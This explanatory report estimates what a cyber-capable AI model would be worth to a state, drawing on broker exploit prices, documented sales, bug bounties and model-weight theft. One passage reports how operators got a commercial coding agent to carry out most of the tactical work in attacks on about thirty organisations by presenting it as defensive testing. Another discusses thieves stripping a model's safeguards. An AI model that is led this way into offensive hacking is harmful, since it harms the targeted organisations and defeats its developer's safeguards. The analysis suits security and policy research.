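# Estimating what a cyber-capable AI model is worth to a state from exploit prices and zero-day lifespans

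## Exploits, zero-days and models that write them

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that could let someone break its security. An exploit is working code that uses one or more vulnerabilities to access or control a system. Intelligence services, militaries and police forces use exploits to get into phones and networks they could not otherwise enter, and a private industry has grown over about twenty years to supply them. In 2026, AI models began to write exploits against well-defended software. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, found in testing that its Claude Mythos Preview could identify and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

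A cyber-capable model is an AI model that can find vulnerabilities and write working exploits with little human help. Governments already buy exploits, so exploit prices, together with data on how long flaws stay secret, offer one way to estimate what such a model would be worth to a state.

An estimate that treats every flaw a model finds as something governments pay for will be wrong. In *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, a paper on the economics of finding and fixing flaws, Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) complain that public debate uses the word "bug" for several products with different buyers and prices.

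### One flaw, from suspicion to access

Suppose a popular messaging app shows a preview of every picture it receives. The code that reads one old picture format does not check the colour table length stated in the file. If the stated length is too small, the app sets aside too little memory and writes the rest of the table over whatever is stored next to it.

A researcher or AI model reading the code notices that nothing seems to check the number. A write-up of this suspicion is a candidate report. It may be mistaken, since an earlier part of the program may already reject such files. Candidate reports have little market value, and they are partly a burden on the software's maintainers, who have to trace the code and find out whether an attacker could really control the input. When Claude Opus 4.6 searched the Firefox browser, Mozilla accepted 22 of 112 submitted reports as vulnerabilities,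 by Pesoli and colleagues' count.

Next, the app's engineers open a specially made picture, watch the app crash, and agree that the flaw is a security problem. It is now a confirmed vulnerability, and the picture that triggers it is a proof of concept. At this stage the app's maker is a lawful buyer. Many software makers run bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities so that the maker can fix them. The maker pays for evidence good enough to act on. It has no use for secrecy after it releases the repair, and the flaw no longer works against phones that have installed the repair.

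The finder may instead keep the flaw secret. It is then a zero-day, a vulnerability that the maker does not know about and has not patched. *Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025), a study of how the United States and China acquire hacking tools, explains that the name refers to the zero days the maker has had to fix the flaw. People in the trade also use "zero-day" for an exploit that relies on such a flaw.

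Getting from a crash to control takes much more work. To turn the picture into an exploit, a developer has to arrange the phone's memory so that the overwritten bytes are ones that matter, such as an address the program is about to jump to, and then steer the app into running the attacker's instructions. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes ExploitBench, a test of these skills from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd. The test uses known flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome. It divides the path from a flaw to full control of the V8 process into 16 capabilities and checks each one automatically. Every model tested could trigger the flaws, but only the more recent ones got any further.

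Even an exploit that works in the laboratory may not be fit to sell. It may sometimes crash the app and alert the target, or it may work on only one version. Buyers care about reliability because they may get only one attempt. DeSombre Bernsen describes testing for these problems as a gamble, because the app's maker may find and patch the flaw in the meantime. Based on interviews with people in the industry, DeSombre Bernsen estimates that a zero-day exploit for a widely used product takes human researchers between six and eighteen months of full-time work, which largely explains why such exploits have been scarce.

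On a modern phone, the exploit so far controls only the messaging app. The operating system confines each app to a sandbox, which stops it from reading the rest of the device. The attacker needs a second exploit to get out of the sandbox and perhaps a third to take over the kernel, the core of the operating system. Exploits joined in this way form an exploit chain. The developer of the picture exploit may not own the other links, and not every exploit fits every chain, so firms often buy the missing ones from exploit brokers, who buy exploits from researchers and resell them, mostly to governments. A single exploit can also be sold to another vendor who needs that one link. Complete chains go to intelligence services or militaries and sell for the highest prices, which run into millions of dollars.

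An exploit's price also depends on the terms of sale. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Risks of Managing a Purchased Cyber Arsenal*, Max Smeets distinguishes exclusive sales, in which one client pays more to be the only customer, from cheaper sales to several clients. The buyer can rarely verify exclusivity, because an exploit may pass through several middlemen, any of whom could have sold it elsewhere. States that build their own exploits also buy them. Leaked CIA documents list fourteen exploits for Apple's iOS, four of which the agency had purchased.

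The chain gets spies into the phone, but to stay there they also need a payload, the malware that collects the data, and a command-and-control system, through which they send instructions and receive data. Both are separate products from the exploit. Even when the exploit is free, someone still has to identify the right phone, deliver the picture to it and avoid detection. Governments without the staff for this can buy access as a service, in which a vendor supplies the exploits and other tools as a package and maintains them for an agreed period. The best-known example is Pegasus, the spyware of the Israeli company NSO Group.

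Eventually someone reports the picture flaw, or the maker notices an attack, and a patch goes out. The flaw is now an N-day, meaning it is publicly known and often patched but still usable against systems that have not been updated. It keeps some value because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program, see what changed, and work out an exploit. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, note that the WannaCry malware of 2017 struck 59 days after the release of a patch that would have stopped it. According to Smeets, mature cyber commands and intelligence agencies still rely mainly on known flaws. A valuation that counts only zero-days therefore leaves out the N-day exploits a model can write.

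### Using a model and holding its weights

A state can use a cyber-capable model by sending requests to the developer's servers, as ordinary customers do, or by running its own copy. Running a copy requires the model weights, which Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, defines as the billions of numbers that make up a model and let anyone with enough computing power run it. The weights never leave the developer's servers when a customer uses the service.

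The developer of a service decides which requests the model will answer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company released one underlying model under two names in June 2026. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 went with fewer safeguards to a small number of approved partners for defensive work. Fable 5's safeguards include training to decline dangerous requests, as well as classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor the exchange and block it when it looks harmful. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. Someone who wanted exploits would therefore get very different value from the two services, even though they use the same weights.

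Monitoring matters when refusals fail. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators got a commercial coding agent to cooperate by presenting the work as defensive testing, then used it for an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work in attacks on about thirty organisations. A state can evidently get real use out of an ordinary account, but this group also exposed its methods and targets to a foreign company, which published them. Between March 2025 and March 2026 Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse, and its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) again lists suspected state-sponsored groups among the users it cut off. Apart from one case of distillation (training another model on a model's answers), none of the misuse in that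 report involved the Fable or Mythos models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). These figures count only the users Anthropic caught.

Access can also end for reasons unrelated to the customer. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1. A foreign intelligence service whose operations relied on either model would have lost access without warning or recourse.

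A state that held the weights would avoid all of this, because it could remove the safeguards, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out, and use the model against secret targets without anyone watching. According to the same report, there were no known, publicly confirmed cases of weight theft as of December 2025, so the comparison is still hypothetical.

The holder of a stolen model must supply the computers to run it. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a national facility that runs capable models for government departments and critical infrastructure would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. A service that only wanted exploits might spend less, or more if it searched a lot of software at once. The theft also doesn't give the holder the developer's next model or the staff's knowledge of how to build one.

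A state can also lawfully download open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Theft would gain it only the abilities that these models lack. In July 2026 the British and American government testing bodies assessed Kimi K3, the strongest open-weight model they had measured on ExploitBench. It gained full control in none of the 41 test cases, while the best closed models averaged about twenty. At that date, stolen weights would have given a state an exploit-writing ability it could not have downloaded.

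### From pricing exploits to pricing a model

An appraiser could value a stock of exploits by looking up what similar ones have sold for, marking down those that seem likely to stop working soon, and adding up the results. A model contains no exploits when the state acquires it, and its value lies in what it will go on to produce. The exploit trade already has something similar on a small scale. DeSombre Bernsen reports that some firms sell subscriptions, charging a flat fee for a year's access to everything they find, so the subscriber is paying for exploits that do not yet exist.

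The value of such a flow depends first on how many exploits the model produces in a year and the price each would fetch. Both figures must refer to the same product, because multiplying the number of candidate reports by the price of a full exploit chain would greatly overstate the value.

If a typical exploit works for years, each year's production adds to a growing stock, but if software makers find and patch the flaws within weeks, the state must keep running the model just to maintain its stock. Running costs, which must be subtracted from the total, include checking the results as well as computing. Pesoli and colleagues calculate that checking can cost about as much as the model's own work.

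The last quantity is the model's lead, the time before rivals and defenders have something as good. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models at the level of Mythos Preview to become widely available within six to twelve months. An exploit written in the last week of the lead might have a lifespan of years, but it might also stop working early, because software makers with equally good models can find the same flaw themselves.

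An exploit that is cheap to produce is not necessarily cheap to buy. Pesoli and colleagues distinguish cost, which limits supply, from price, which also reflects how useful the exploit is to the buyer, how scarce and exclusive it is, what legal risk it carries and whether an easier route leads to the same target. Stolen passwords often provide such a route. A model that wrote exploits in large numbers would make them less scarce, so today's prices are a more reliable guide to the value of its first few exploits than to the value of its thousandth.

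### Who would use the figure

A government deciding whether to steal a model's weights needs to know its net gain. This is the value of what the weights would let it do beyond what its own hackers, its purchases, its accounts with commercial services and open-weight models already allow, minus the cost of the theft and of running the copy. This gain varies by state. A state with a full stock of exploits may gain little from more, and one without trained operators may be unable to use them.

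To set a security budget, the laboratory that owns the model needs to estimate the loss a given measure would avoid, which is the harm from a theft multiplied by how much the measure lowers the chance of one. The thief's gain matters only indirectly, as a hint of how much an attacker would be willing to spend. It is a poor substitute for the laboratory's own loss, because a thief who copies the model leaves the laboratory with the original and probably most of its customers. The laboratory would lose the advantage of being the only one to have the model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that developers spend hundreds of millions of dollars on computing, data and engineering for that advantage.

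A regulator has to count losses that neither the thief nor the laboratory bears. *AI Security Priorities* mentions two. The developer's country could lose years of technological advantage, and the thief could remove the model's safeguards and pass it on to others. The second shows how much the thief's gain can differ from the public's loss. A state that published stolen weights would lose most of its own advantage, because every rival would then have the same model, but the harm to the public would be at its greatest.

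## What brokers and governments pay for exploits

Public figures for exploit prices are either list prices, the maximum a broker advertises for a type of exploit, or realised prices, the sum a buyer paid in a documented sale. Realised prices are scarce, mostly about ten years old, and usually lower than list prices, which are easy to find and fairly recent. An estimate of a model's value based on what its exploits would sell for can change tenfold depending on which prices it uses.

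Both kinds appear in *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), which AI research agents compiled from news reports, leaked documents and archived price lists. It is useful for finding the original sources, but it contains errors, including wrong dates for the best-documented sale. Figures supported only by this compilation are therefore provisional.

### How a sale works

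Suppose the developer of the picture exploit for the messaging app wants to sell it to a government. According to DeSombre Bernsen, the developer has to find an existing government contract to sell through or know the right official, so hackers without former government colleagues usually go to middlemen. These brokers know what each buyer wants, which the developer usually doesn't. *Mythical Beasts* (Roberts, Graham and Renwick-Archibold, 2026), a study based on interviews with people in the trade, found that successful brokers maintain regular relationships with officials and private buyers in a business that depends on reputation and word of mouth.

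As a result, offers for the same exploit can vary widely. Charlie Miller, an American security researcher, described in 2007 how he had tried to sell a Linux exploit to the US government. According to *Confirmed Historical Prices*, one agency offered $10,000, and another offered $80,000 on condition that the exploit worked on a particular version of Linux. Miller eventually accepted $50,000 without the condition.

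Buyers want proof that an exploit works, but the developer cannot fully prove it without handing over the exploit. American buyers may insist on reliability tests, which take time and money. DeSombre Bernsen notes that an outside firm running these tests may compete with the developer and could steal the technique. Loeb (2016) reports on Vlad Tsyrklevich's analysis of leaked emails from one buyer, the Italian spyware company Hacking Team, which suggest a high level of distrust between buyers and sellers. Max Smeets writes in an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations that the risks are smallest when the same developers, brokers and buyers deal with each other repeatedly.

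The buyer and seller also have to agree on who else may have the exploit. In 2024 a seller on a criminal forum asked half a bitcoin, about $30,000, for a copy of an exploit against Fortinet's VPN software, and twice that for exclusive rights. Brokers who supply governments usually want exclusivity. The broker Zerodium typically bought on exclusive terms, according to *Dark deals unveiling the underground market of exploits*, and ForkLog reports that Crowdfense, a broker in Dubai, signs a non-disclosure agreement with the hacker. Vendors to some American agencies told DeSombre Bernsen that they avoid selling even unrelated products to a second agency for fear of offending the first.

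An American agency that buys a single exploit must submit it to the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which several agencies decide whether to keep the flaw secret or tell the software's maker. It can get a waiver only for a pressing national security need. If they decide to tell the maker, the resulting patch ends the exploit's usefulness as a zero-day for all its buyers.

Some buyers pay in instalments, which protects them if the flaw becomes public soon after the sale. According to *Confirmed Historical Prices*, Hacking Team agreed to pay Vitaliy Toropov, a Russian developer, $45,000 for an exploit against Adobe Flash, then a common browser plug-in, in monthly payments of 50, 25 and 25 percent. For a later Flash exploit the split was 60, 20 and 20 percent. If Adobe had repaired the first flaw after one payment and Hacking Team had stopped paying, Toropov would have kept $22,500. If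 there were a 10 percent chance each month that the flaw stopped working and the payments ended, the seller would receive, on average, all of the first payment, 90 percent of the second and 81 percent of the third, or about $41,700 (93 percent of the price). A longer schedule or a shorter-lived flaw would lower that figure.

The developer's work may continue for as long as the customer uses the exploit. An update to the messaging app can leave the flaw in place but rearrange the app's memory, so that the exploit crashes until the developer adapts it. If a patch removes the flaw, the customer needs a new exploit. *What Is a Bug Worth?*, a pricing guide adapted from a talk by the exploit developer Mark Dowd, treats maintenance as a normal obligation in sales to governments. A contract's total value may therefore include months of labour as well as the exploit.

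Brokers who work on commission take a modest share. *Confirmed Historical Prices* cites a 2012 *Forbes* story in which a broker known as the grugq arranged the sale of an iPhone exploit to an American government contractor for $250,000. His commission was 15 percent, so the developer would have kept $212,500. In 2019, Maor Shwartz, another broker, gave similar rates of 15 percent for governments and 17 percent for companies.

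Commissions of that size cannot explain the mark-ups some customers pay. A former official of the White House's cyber office told DeSombre Bernsen that a researcher who doesn't know the market may sell a good bug for $100,000 that could cost the final customer $750,000 to $1 million. If each middleman kept 15 percent, it would take twelve to fourteen of them to produce that gap. More likely, some middlemen buy exploits outright and resell them for whatever the next buyer will pay, or add work of their own, such as testing an exploit or combining it with others. Roberts and colleagues describe brokers who sell to other brokers and who bundle components so that spyware vendors need not negotiate for each one. A state that acquired a model would avoid paying the final price, which may be several times what the exploit's developer received.

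### What brokers advertise

Zerodium, founded in 2015 by the people behind the French exploit firm Vupen, was the first broker to publish a full price chart. Its highest prices were for exploit chains that take over a phone remotely, above all zero-click chains, which need no action from the target. A one-click exploit costs less because the target has to open a link or file. Persistence, the ability to survive a restart, raises the price. According to Pesoli and colleagues, buyers pay the highest prices for a working capability that meets demanding conditions, which also include reliability and a low risk of detection.

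The table gives the maximums that *Confirmed Historical Prices* collected from Zerodium and Crowdfense.

| Target | Zerodium, November 2015 | Zerodium, 2019 | Crowdfense, 2019 | Crowdfense, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone, full chain | $500,000 | $2 million | $3 million | $5–7 million |
| Android phone, full chain | $100,000 | $2.5 million | $3 million | $5 million |
| Messaging app, zero-click | no category | $1.5 million | $1.5 million | $3–5 million |
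| Chrome browser | $80,000 | $500,000 | $1.5 million | $3 million |
| Safari browser | $80,000 | no figure | $500,000 | $3.5 million |

Zerodium raised its iPhone maximum to $1.5 million in September 2016, added messaging apps at $500,000 in August 2017, and in September 2019 offered more for an Android chain than for an iPhone chain for the first time. Wallarm, a security company, quotes the same $2.5 million maximum from Zerodium's website. The compilation takes the higher Android price as a sign that Android had become more secure. But according to Pesoli and colleagues, prices rise when a platform becomes harder to exploit and can fall when sellers offer too many exploits of one type, so a glut of iPhone exploits could also have put the Android price above the iPhone price.

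The highest price on Crowdfense's 2024 list was $9 million, for a zero-click chain that arrives by text message. The programme's advertised total of more than $30 million is a budget for all purchases and doesn't show how much Crowdfense has spent.

Operation Zero, a Russian broker, made the most famous offer. According to *Confirmed Historical Prices*, it advertised up to $200,000 for various exploits after its founding in 2021. In September 2023 it announced up to $20 million for a full chain against an iPhone or Android phone. In March 2025 it offered up to $4 million for a full chain that starts from the messaging app Telegram. By August 2025 it had reportedly cut its phone offer to $2.5 million, one-eighth of the 2023 figure. Because the offer changed so much in two years, it is weak evidence of what a phone chain is worth.

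Zerodium closed in 2025. Trend Micro's *How State Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* surveyed public price lists in early 2026 and found Crowdfense still advertising its $30 million programme. The United States sanctioned Operation Zero in February 2026, which bars Americans from dealing with it but does not bind its Russian customers. New firms also enter the market. In August 2025, *TechCrunch* reported that a start-up was offering $20 million for tools able to hack any smartphone, a story the Trend Micro survey cites.

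In a paper for the 2022 Workshop on the Economics of Information Security, Matthias Dellago, Andrew Simpson and Daniel Woods found that exploit brokers' published maximum prices rose about 44 percent a year, according to *Confirmed Historical Prices*. At that rate, prices double in just under two years.

In the table, the rate of price growth depends heavily on the product and period. Zerodium's maximum for iPhones grew by about 55 percent a year between November 2015 and January 2019, and its maximum for Android by more than 130 percent a year up to September 2019. Crowdfense's list prices mostly rose more slowly over the following five years, by 11 to 18 percent a year for iPhones, 11 percent for Android phones and 15 percent for Chrome. Only Safari, at 48 percent, kept pace with the earlier trend. The 44 percent rate is therefore a poor basis for a forecast. At that rate, Zerodium's $2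 million for an iPhone chain in 2019 would have grown to about $12 million by 2024, roughly twice what Crowdfense then offered.

That growth rate is also based on advertised prices. In a newsletter, the exploit broker known as the grugq (2022) mocked a journal article's analysis of Zerodium's "brochures" and compared the methods of such papers to monkeys with dartboards. The post gives no argument or rival figures, but a broker is better placed than most to know how little advertised prices may have to do with actual sales.

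### What buyers have paid

The fullest set of prices actually paid comes from Hacking Team. In 2015 an intruder published about 400 gigabytes of the company's emails and files, from which Tsyrklevich reconstructed its purchases. According to the summary in *Confirmed Historical Prices*, the company bought three non-exclusive Flash exploits from Toropov between 2013 and 2015 for $45,000, $40,000 and $39,000. It paid $80,500 for an exclusive Adobe Reader exploit for which the seller had asked $100,000. An exclusive exploit that gave an attacker higher privileges on Windows cost $95,000, down from $150,000. A pair of exploits that worked together, one for Reader and one for the Windows kernel, cost about $200,000.

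These sums do not consistently match the list prices of the time. In November 2015 Zerodium offered up to $80,000 for a Flash or Reader exploit and up to $50,000 for one that raised an attacker's privileges on a desktop operating system. Hacking Team had paid about half the list price for Flash, almost exactly the list price for Reader, and nearly double for Windows. The Flash price was lower partly because Toropov was free to sell the exploits again. Hacking Team also bought the Reader and Windows exploits from brokers, whereas Zerodium's list showed what a broker would pay a researcher.

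*Confirmed Historical Prices* states that brokers have historically paid 30 to 70 percent of their advertised maximums, and it credits the finding to Dellago and colleagues. Calculating such a percentage requires a broker's payment and the same broker's list price for the same product, but none of the sales in the compilation includes both. The percentage may be right, but without better support it should not be used to convert list prices into estimates of what brokers paid.

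For phones, the most useful sale is the FBI's purchase from Azimuth Security, an Australian firm that Dowd co-founded. In 2016 the FBI paid $900,000 for a way past the passcode of an iPhone 5C that had belonged to one of the attackers in San Bernardino, California, as *The Washington Post* reported in 2021. The FBI had the phone, so the exploit did not have to reach it over a network or stay hidden from its owner, as a remote chain must. But the $900,000 is what the final customer paid, so it includes any middleman's share.

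Some prices cover packages of exploits. In 2011 Endgame, an American contractor, reportedly charged $2.5 million a year for 25 zero-days, an average of $100,000 each. The subscriber did not choose the exploits individually, and Endgame may have supplied the same ones to other subscribers.

The US National Security Agency, one of the world's best-funded intelligence agencies, had $25.1 million in its 2013 budget for covert purchases of software vulnerabilities. The figure comes from classified budget documents that Edward Snowden leaked and *The Washington Post* reported. The number of purchases is unknown, so the average price can't be calculated. The money would have bought about 250 exploits at Endgame's average price, about 28 at the price of the San Bernardino tool, and fewer than three of the text-message chains at the top of Crowdfense's 2024 list.

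### The exploits Peter Williams stole

In the best-documented recent sale, Peter Williams stole at least eight exploit components from his employer's secure network and sold them to a Russian broker for cryptocurrency between April 2022 and August 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. Williams was the general manager of Trenchant, which Help Net Security's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months for selling stolen cyber-exploit trade secrets* (2026) identifies as the cyber division of the defence contractor L3Harris. He pleaded guilty on October 29, 2025, and was sentenced to 87 months in prison on February 24, 2026. *Confirmed Historical Prices* dates the sentence to October 2025, the month of the plea.

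The prosecutors did not name the broker, but Particle's *Ex-L3Harris Cyber Unit Chief Gets 87 Months for Selling Zero-Day Tools* reports that US authorities sanctioned Operation Zero alongside the sentence. The U.S. Department of Justice dates the sanctions to the day of the sentence, two days earlier than the compilation does.

Williams signed contracts worth up to $4 million, which provided for a payment when he delivered the components and periodic payments for support. He received $1.3 million, an average of $162,500 for each of the eight components. Even in a written contract, the stated value may be about three times what the seller has been paid.

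Operation Zero's $20 million offer is 123 times that average, but it was for a complete chain against a phone, while Williams sold components. The comparison is therefore misleading, although *Confirmed Historical Prices* calls the gap the most important data point in modern pricing analysis. A phone chain may need three or more components, and the prosecutors did not say which products the eight components worked against or whether they fitted together. If they formed two complete chains, for example, the broker paid $650,000 per chain.

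The terms were different too. Williams's employer had meant to sell the components only to the US government and selected allies, so the broker was buying tools that others might already be using. It also risked the theft being discovered and software makers then fixing the flaws. Williams was in a poor position to bargain because he could not openly invite rival bids or sue a buyer for not paying. The offers also changed while he was selling. When the thefts began in 2022, Operation Zero was reportedly advertising no more than $200,000 for an exploit, which makes $162,500 look like a fairly ordinary price.

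Williams also admitted that he had cost his employer $35 million. That is nearly 27 times what he received, so his proceeds were a poor guide to the loss. The department did not break the loss down, but some of it may be sales the company could no longer make once a hostile state had the same tools.

### How far to trust each kind of figure

The sources of price evidence can be put in order of how well they establish that someone paid a particular sum.

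1. Court records, such as Williams's guilty plea. A defendant has admitted the facts and a judge has accepted the plea.
2. Leaked emails, contracts and budgets. Their authors wrote them for their own use, with no wish to impress the public, although a contract may state more than the buyer eventually paid.
3. News reports that name the buyer, the seller and the sum, such as *The Washington Post*'s account of the San Bernardino phone.
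4. Statements by people in the trade, such as the former official's account of a $100,000 bug that reaches the customer at up to $1 million. They may describe a typical case or a memorable one.
5. Broker price lists. They show what a broker was willing to advertise, and no outsider can tell whether it ever paid the maximum.
6. Advertisements on criminal forums, where the seller may not have a working exploit at all.

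Forum prices can be high. EngineerIT's *Half of dark web exploit listings target zero-day vulnerabilities* reports that Kaspersky analysed more than 20 listings and found average asking prices of about $100,000 for exploits that run an attacker's code remotely and $60,000 for those that raise privileges. Security Affairs describes a criminal who offered $3 million for a zero-click exploit, though nobody has shown that the criminal bought one. Zerodium's maximum for a similar exploit against Windows 10 was $1 million at the time.

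People often repeat brokers' advertised maximum prices as if they were actual payments. In *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, Vlcek writes that brokers are "paying up to $9 million" for a phone exploit chain and that Chrome and Safari exploits "trade at $3 million". These figures closely match the top prices on Crowdfense's list, and no documented sale comes near them.

The best-documented sales are not necessarily typical. The Williams case, for example, has the strongest evidence of payment but some of the most unusual terms. Outsiders learn about a sale when someone has broken into a company's files, leaked classified documents, talked to a journalist or gone to prison, so the public record misses discreet sellers and careful intelligence services. The known buyers and sellers are mostly American, European and Israeli, so almost nothing is known about prices in China, which has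 a large exploit industry of its own.

The gaps probably make the realised prices look too low, because buyers guard the most valuable chains most closely and Hacking Team bought mostly exploits for desktop programs. The same problem affects earlier estimates. *Malware and Exploits on the Dark Web* (2022) repeats price ranges from 2012, including $100,000 to $250,000 for an iPhone exploit and $30,000 to $60,000 for Android, but warns that many expensive purchases probably happen in more secretive circles. List prices are too high, because a broker gains attention by advertising a large number and has to pay it only for an exploit that meets every condition.

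The gap between realised prices and list prices looks larger than it is because they come from different years. Most realised prices date from 2007 to 2016, while the list prices that people quote date from 2019 or later. If the $900,000 that the FBI paid in 2016 had grown as fast as Crowdfense's prices for phone exploits, at 11 to 18 percent a year, a similar tool would have cost $2.1 million to $3.4 million in 2024. The list price for a remote chain is two or three times that, compared with six or seven times what the FBI paid.

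### Prices by type of product

The ranges below are illustrative, based on these figures, and cover exploits against current, widely used products. The low price is the closest documented sale, not adjusted for age. The high price is the largest offer from an established broker, except for the single chain component, where the only guide is the former official's price to the final customer. The ranges exclude Operation Zero's $20 million offer because the broker withdrew it. The middle price is the geometric mean (the square root of the product of the low and high prices), which suits ranges where the high price is several times the low one. For a phone chain, the middle price is $2.8 million, which is within the range for the San Bernardino tool at 2024 prices.

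The table omits edge devices, the routers and VPN gateways that connect an organisation's network to the internet, because the evidence on their exploit prices consists mainly of asking prices and contest prizes. Trend Micro considers these exploits cheap for the access they provide. Of the rows included, messaging has the weakest evidence, since both ends of its price range come from advertisements.

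| Product | Low | Middle | High | Basis for the low price | Basis for the high price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit for a desktop program or plug-in | $39,000 | $120,000 | $400,000 | Hacking Team's last Flash purchase, 2015 | Zerodium's maximum for Outlook, 2019 |
| Single component of a chain | $95,000 | $310,000 | $1 million | Hacking Team's Windows purchase, 2014 | Former official's price to the final customer |
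| Browser chain | $200,000 | $840,000 | $3.5 million | Hacking Team's Reader and kernel exploits, 2014 | Crowdfense's maximum for Safari, 2024 |
| Zero-click exploit for a messaging app | $500,000 | $1.6 million | $5 million | Zerodium's first maximum for messaging apps, 2017 | Crowdfense's maximum for WhatsApp or iMessage, 2024 |
| Full remote chain for a phone | $900,000 | $2.8 million | $9 million | FBI's payment for the San Bernardino phone, 2016 | Crowdfense's maximum for a text-message chain, 2024 |

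## What bug bounties pay and what they measure

Software makers also publish prices for flaws, and unlike brokers, many of them report how much they pay out each year. Makers pay these bounties so they can fix the flaws, so the amounts may not be a conservative estimate of what an exploit is worth to a government that wants to use it.

### What the maker buys

Suppose the messaging app with the picture flaw belonged to Apple. To claim a reward, the finder would have to send what Apple calls a complete and actionable report, which explains the flaw, gives steps to reproduce it, and includes a working exploit or reliable proof of concept. Apple pays only the first person to send such a report, even if someone else described the same flaw earlier in less detail. Apple's *Terms and Conditions* forbid the finder from telling anyone else until the company has released an update and published a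 security advisory. Apple resolves most reports within 90 days, so the reward usually pays for a few months of silence at most.

Google has similar terms for its Chrome browser. It does not pay for a flaw that its own automated testing finds within 48 hours of the report, or for one that a broker submits, according to its *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) News and FAQ*. It normally makes reports public 14 weeks after fixing the flaw.

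A software maker will accept less finished work than a government will, because it doesn't need the exploit to stay secret, work reliably or be maintained. Google encourages researchers to report a Chrome bug at once and send the exploit later, ideally within six weeks. Apple lets a researcher claim a reward for part of an exploit chain, then reassesses the reward if the researcher submits the whole chain before the fix.

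### Advertised awards and actual payments

In October 2025 Apple announced higher maximum awards, which took effect the following month.

| Attack on an Apple device | Old maximum | New maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Remote, zero-click chain | $1 million | $2 million |
| Remote, one-click chain | $250,000 | $1 million |
| Wireless attack from nearby | $250,000 | $1 million |
| Physical access to a locked device | $250,000 | $500,000 |
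| Malicious app that escapes its sandbox | $150,000 | $500,000 |

Apple raises a bounty by 50 percent if the flaw is new in a test version of its software, and by 100 percent if the exploit defeats Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that protects people at risk of targeted spyware. A zero-click chain that earned both bonuses would pay $5 million.

Awards rise steeply as an exploit gets closer to full control. For an attack through the Safari browser, Apple pays up to $10,000 for running code inside the process that displays a web page, $300,000 for also escaping the browser's sandbox, and $1 million for reaching the kernel.

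Actual payments are much smaller on average. Apple paid more than $35 million to over 800 researchers between 2020 and October 2025, an average of about $44,000 each. Several individual rewards were $500,000. Google paid $17.1 million to 747 researchers in 2025, up from $11.8 million to 660 in 2024, according to heise online's *Google*. The 2025 total was a record, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. The average per researcher therefore rose from about $17,900 to $22,900. Google's largest single reward in 2025 was $250,000, CyberMaterial reports.

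The average payment per report is lower still. At four live hacking events in 2025, Google paid about $2.9 million for around 384 reports, or roughly $7,700 each. The security company Sophos offered up to $80,000 for a flaw in one of its products that year, but paid $59,400 in total for about 52 reports, or roughly $1,100 each.

Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative pays for flaws in other companies' products and reports them to the makers. Its Pwn2Own contests require competitors to break into a device or program in front of the organisers. In 2024 the contests paid more than $3.5 million for 148 zero-days, according to Trend ZDI, an average of about $23,600 each. The contests were only part of the initiative's work, and it published 1,741 advisories that year. In January 2025 a Tokyo contest on car systems and chargers paid $886,250 for 49 zero-days, according to *Pwn2Own 2025*, and that autumn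 an Irish contest paid about $1 million for 73. The makers then had 90 days to release patches before the initiative disclosed the flaws, according to Daily Security Review's *Pwn2Own Ireland 2025*.

These averages are prices per flaw, and an exploit may use several. SecurityBrief Asia reports that one team at the Irish contest won $100,000 for combining eight flaws to take over a router and then a storage device. That works out to $12,500 per flaw. Many contest targets are also devices that intelligence services rarely pay much to break into, such as smart speakers and car chargers.

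### One iPhone chain, two buyers

Bounties and brokers' price lists match most closely on a zero-click chain that takes over an up-to-date iPhone. Apple offers up to $2 million for one before bonuses. In its 2024 list, Crowdfense offered $5 million to $7 million for a full iPhone chain, or 2.5 to 3.5 times as much. Both figures are advertised maximums.

Part of the difference between broker prices and bounties compensates the seller for what they give up. Google's Chrome team acknowledges that brokers may pay more, but argues that they are also paying for the finder's silence and acceptance that the buyer may use the flaw against people such as activists and dissidents. A researcher who reports a flaw to the software's maker can publish the work and take credit for it, which helps to win jobs and clients.

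Someone who sells through a broker may also have to maintain the exploit for months and risks losing instalments of the payment. Apple doesn't require maintenance. Its operating systems contain markers called Target Flags, which researchers capture to prove how much control an exploit gives them. Apple can then confirm the reward before it fixes the flaw. But awards are at Apple's sole discretion, and a researcher who is second to report a flaw gets nothing.

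Suppose a broker advertises $6 million but offers half that for a particular chain. If it pays in the same instalments as Hacking Team did for its first Flash exploit, and there is again a 10 percent chance each month that payments end, the seller can expect about $2.8 million. If maintenance costs $500,000 in labour, $2.3 million remains, only slightly more than Apple's $2 million. Apart from the instalment terms, these assumptions are invented, but the example shows that different terms could account for most of a threefold gap in advertised prices.

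The law also affects where finders sell. Apple promises that researchers who follow its rules will not be in breach of its software licences. Researchers who sell to a broker get no such promise, and an American who sold to Operation Zero would now violate US sanctions. Apple will not pay anyone who is in a country under US embargo or on a US sanctions list, so a skilled developer in Iran can sell only to a government, a broker or a criminal buyer.

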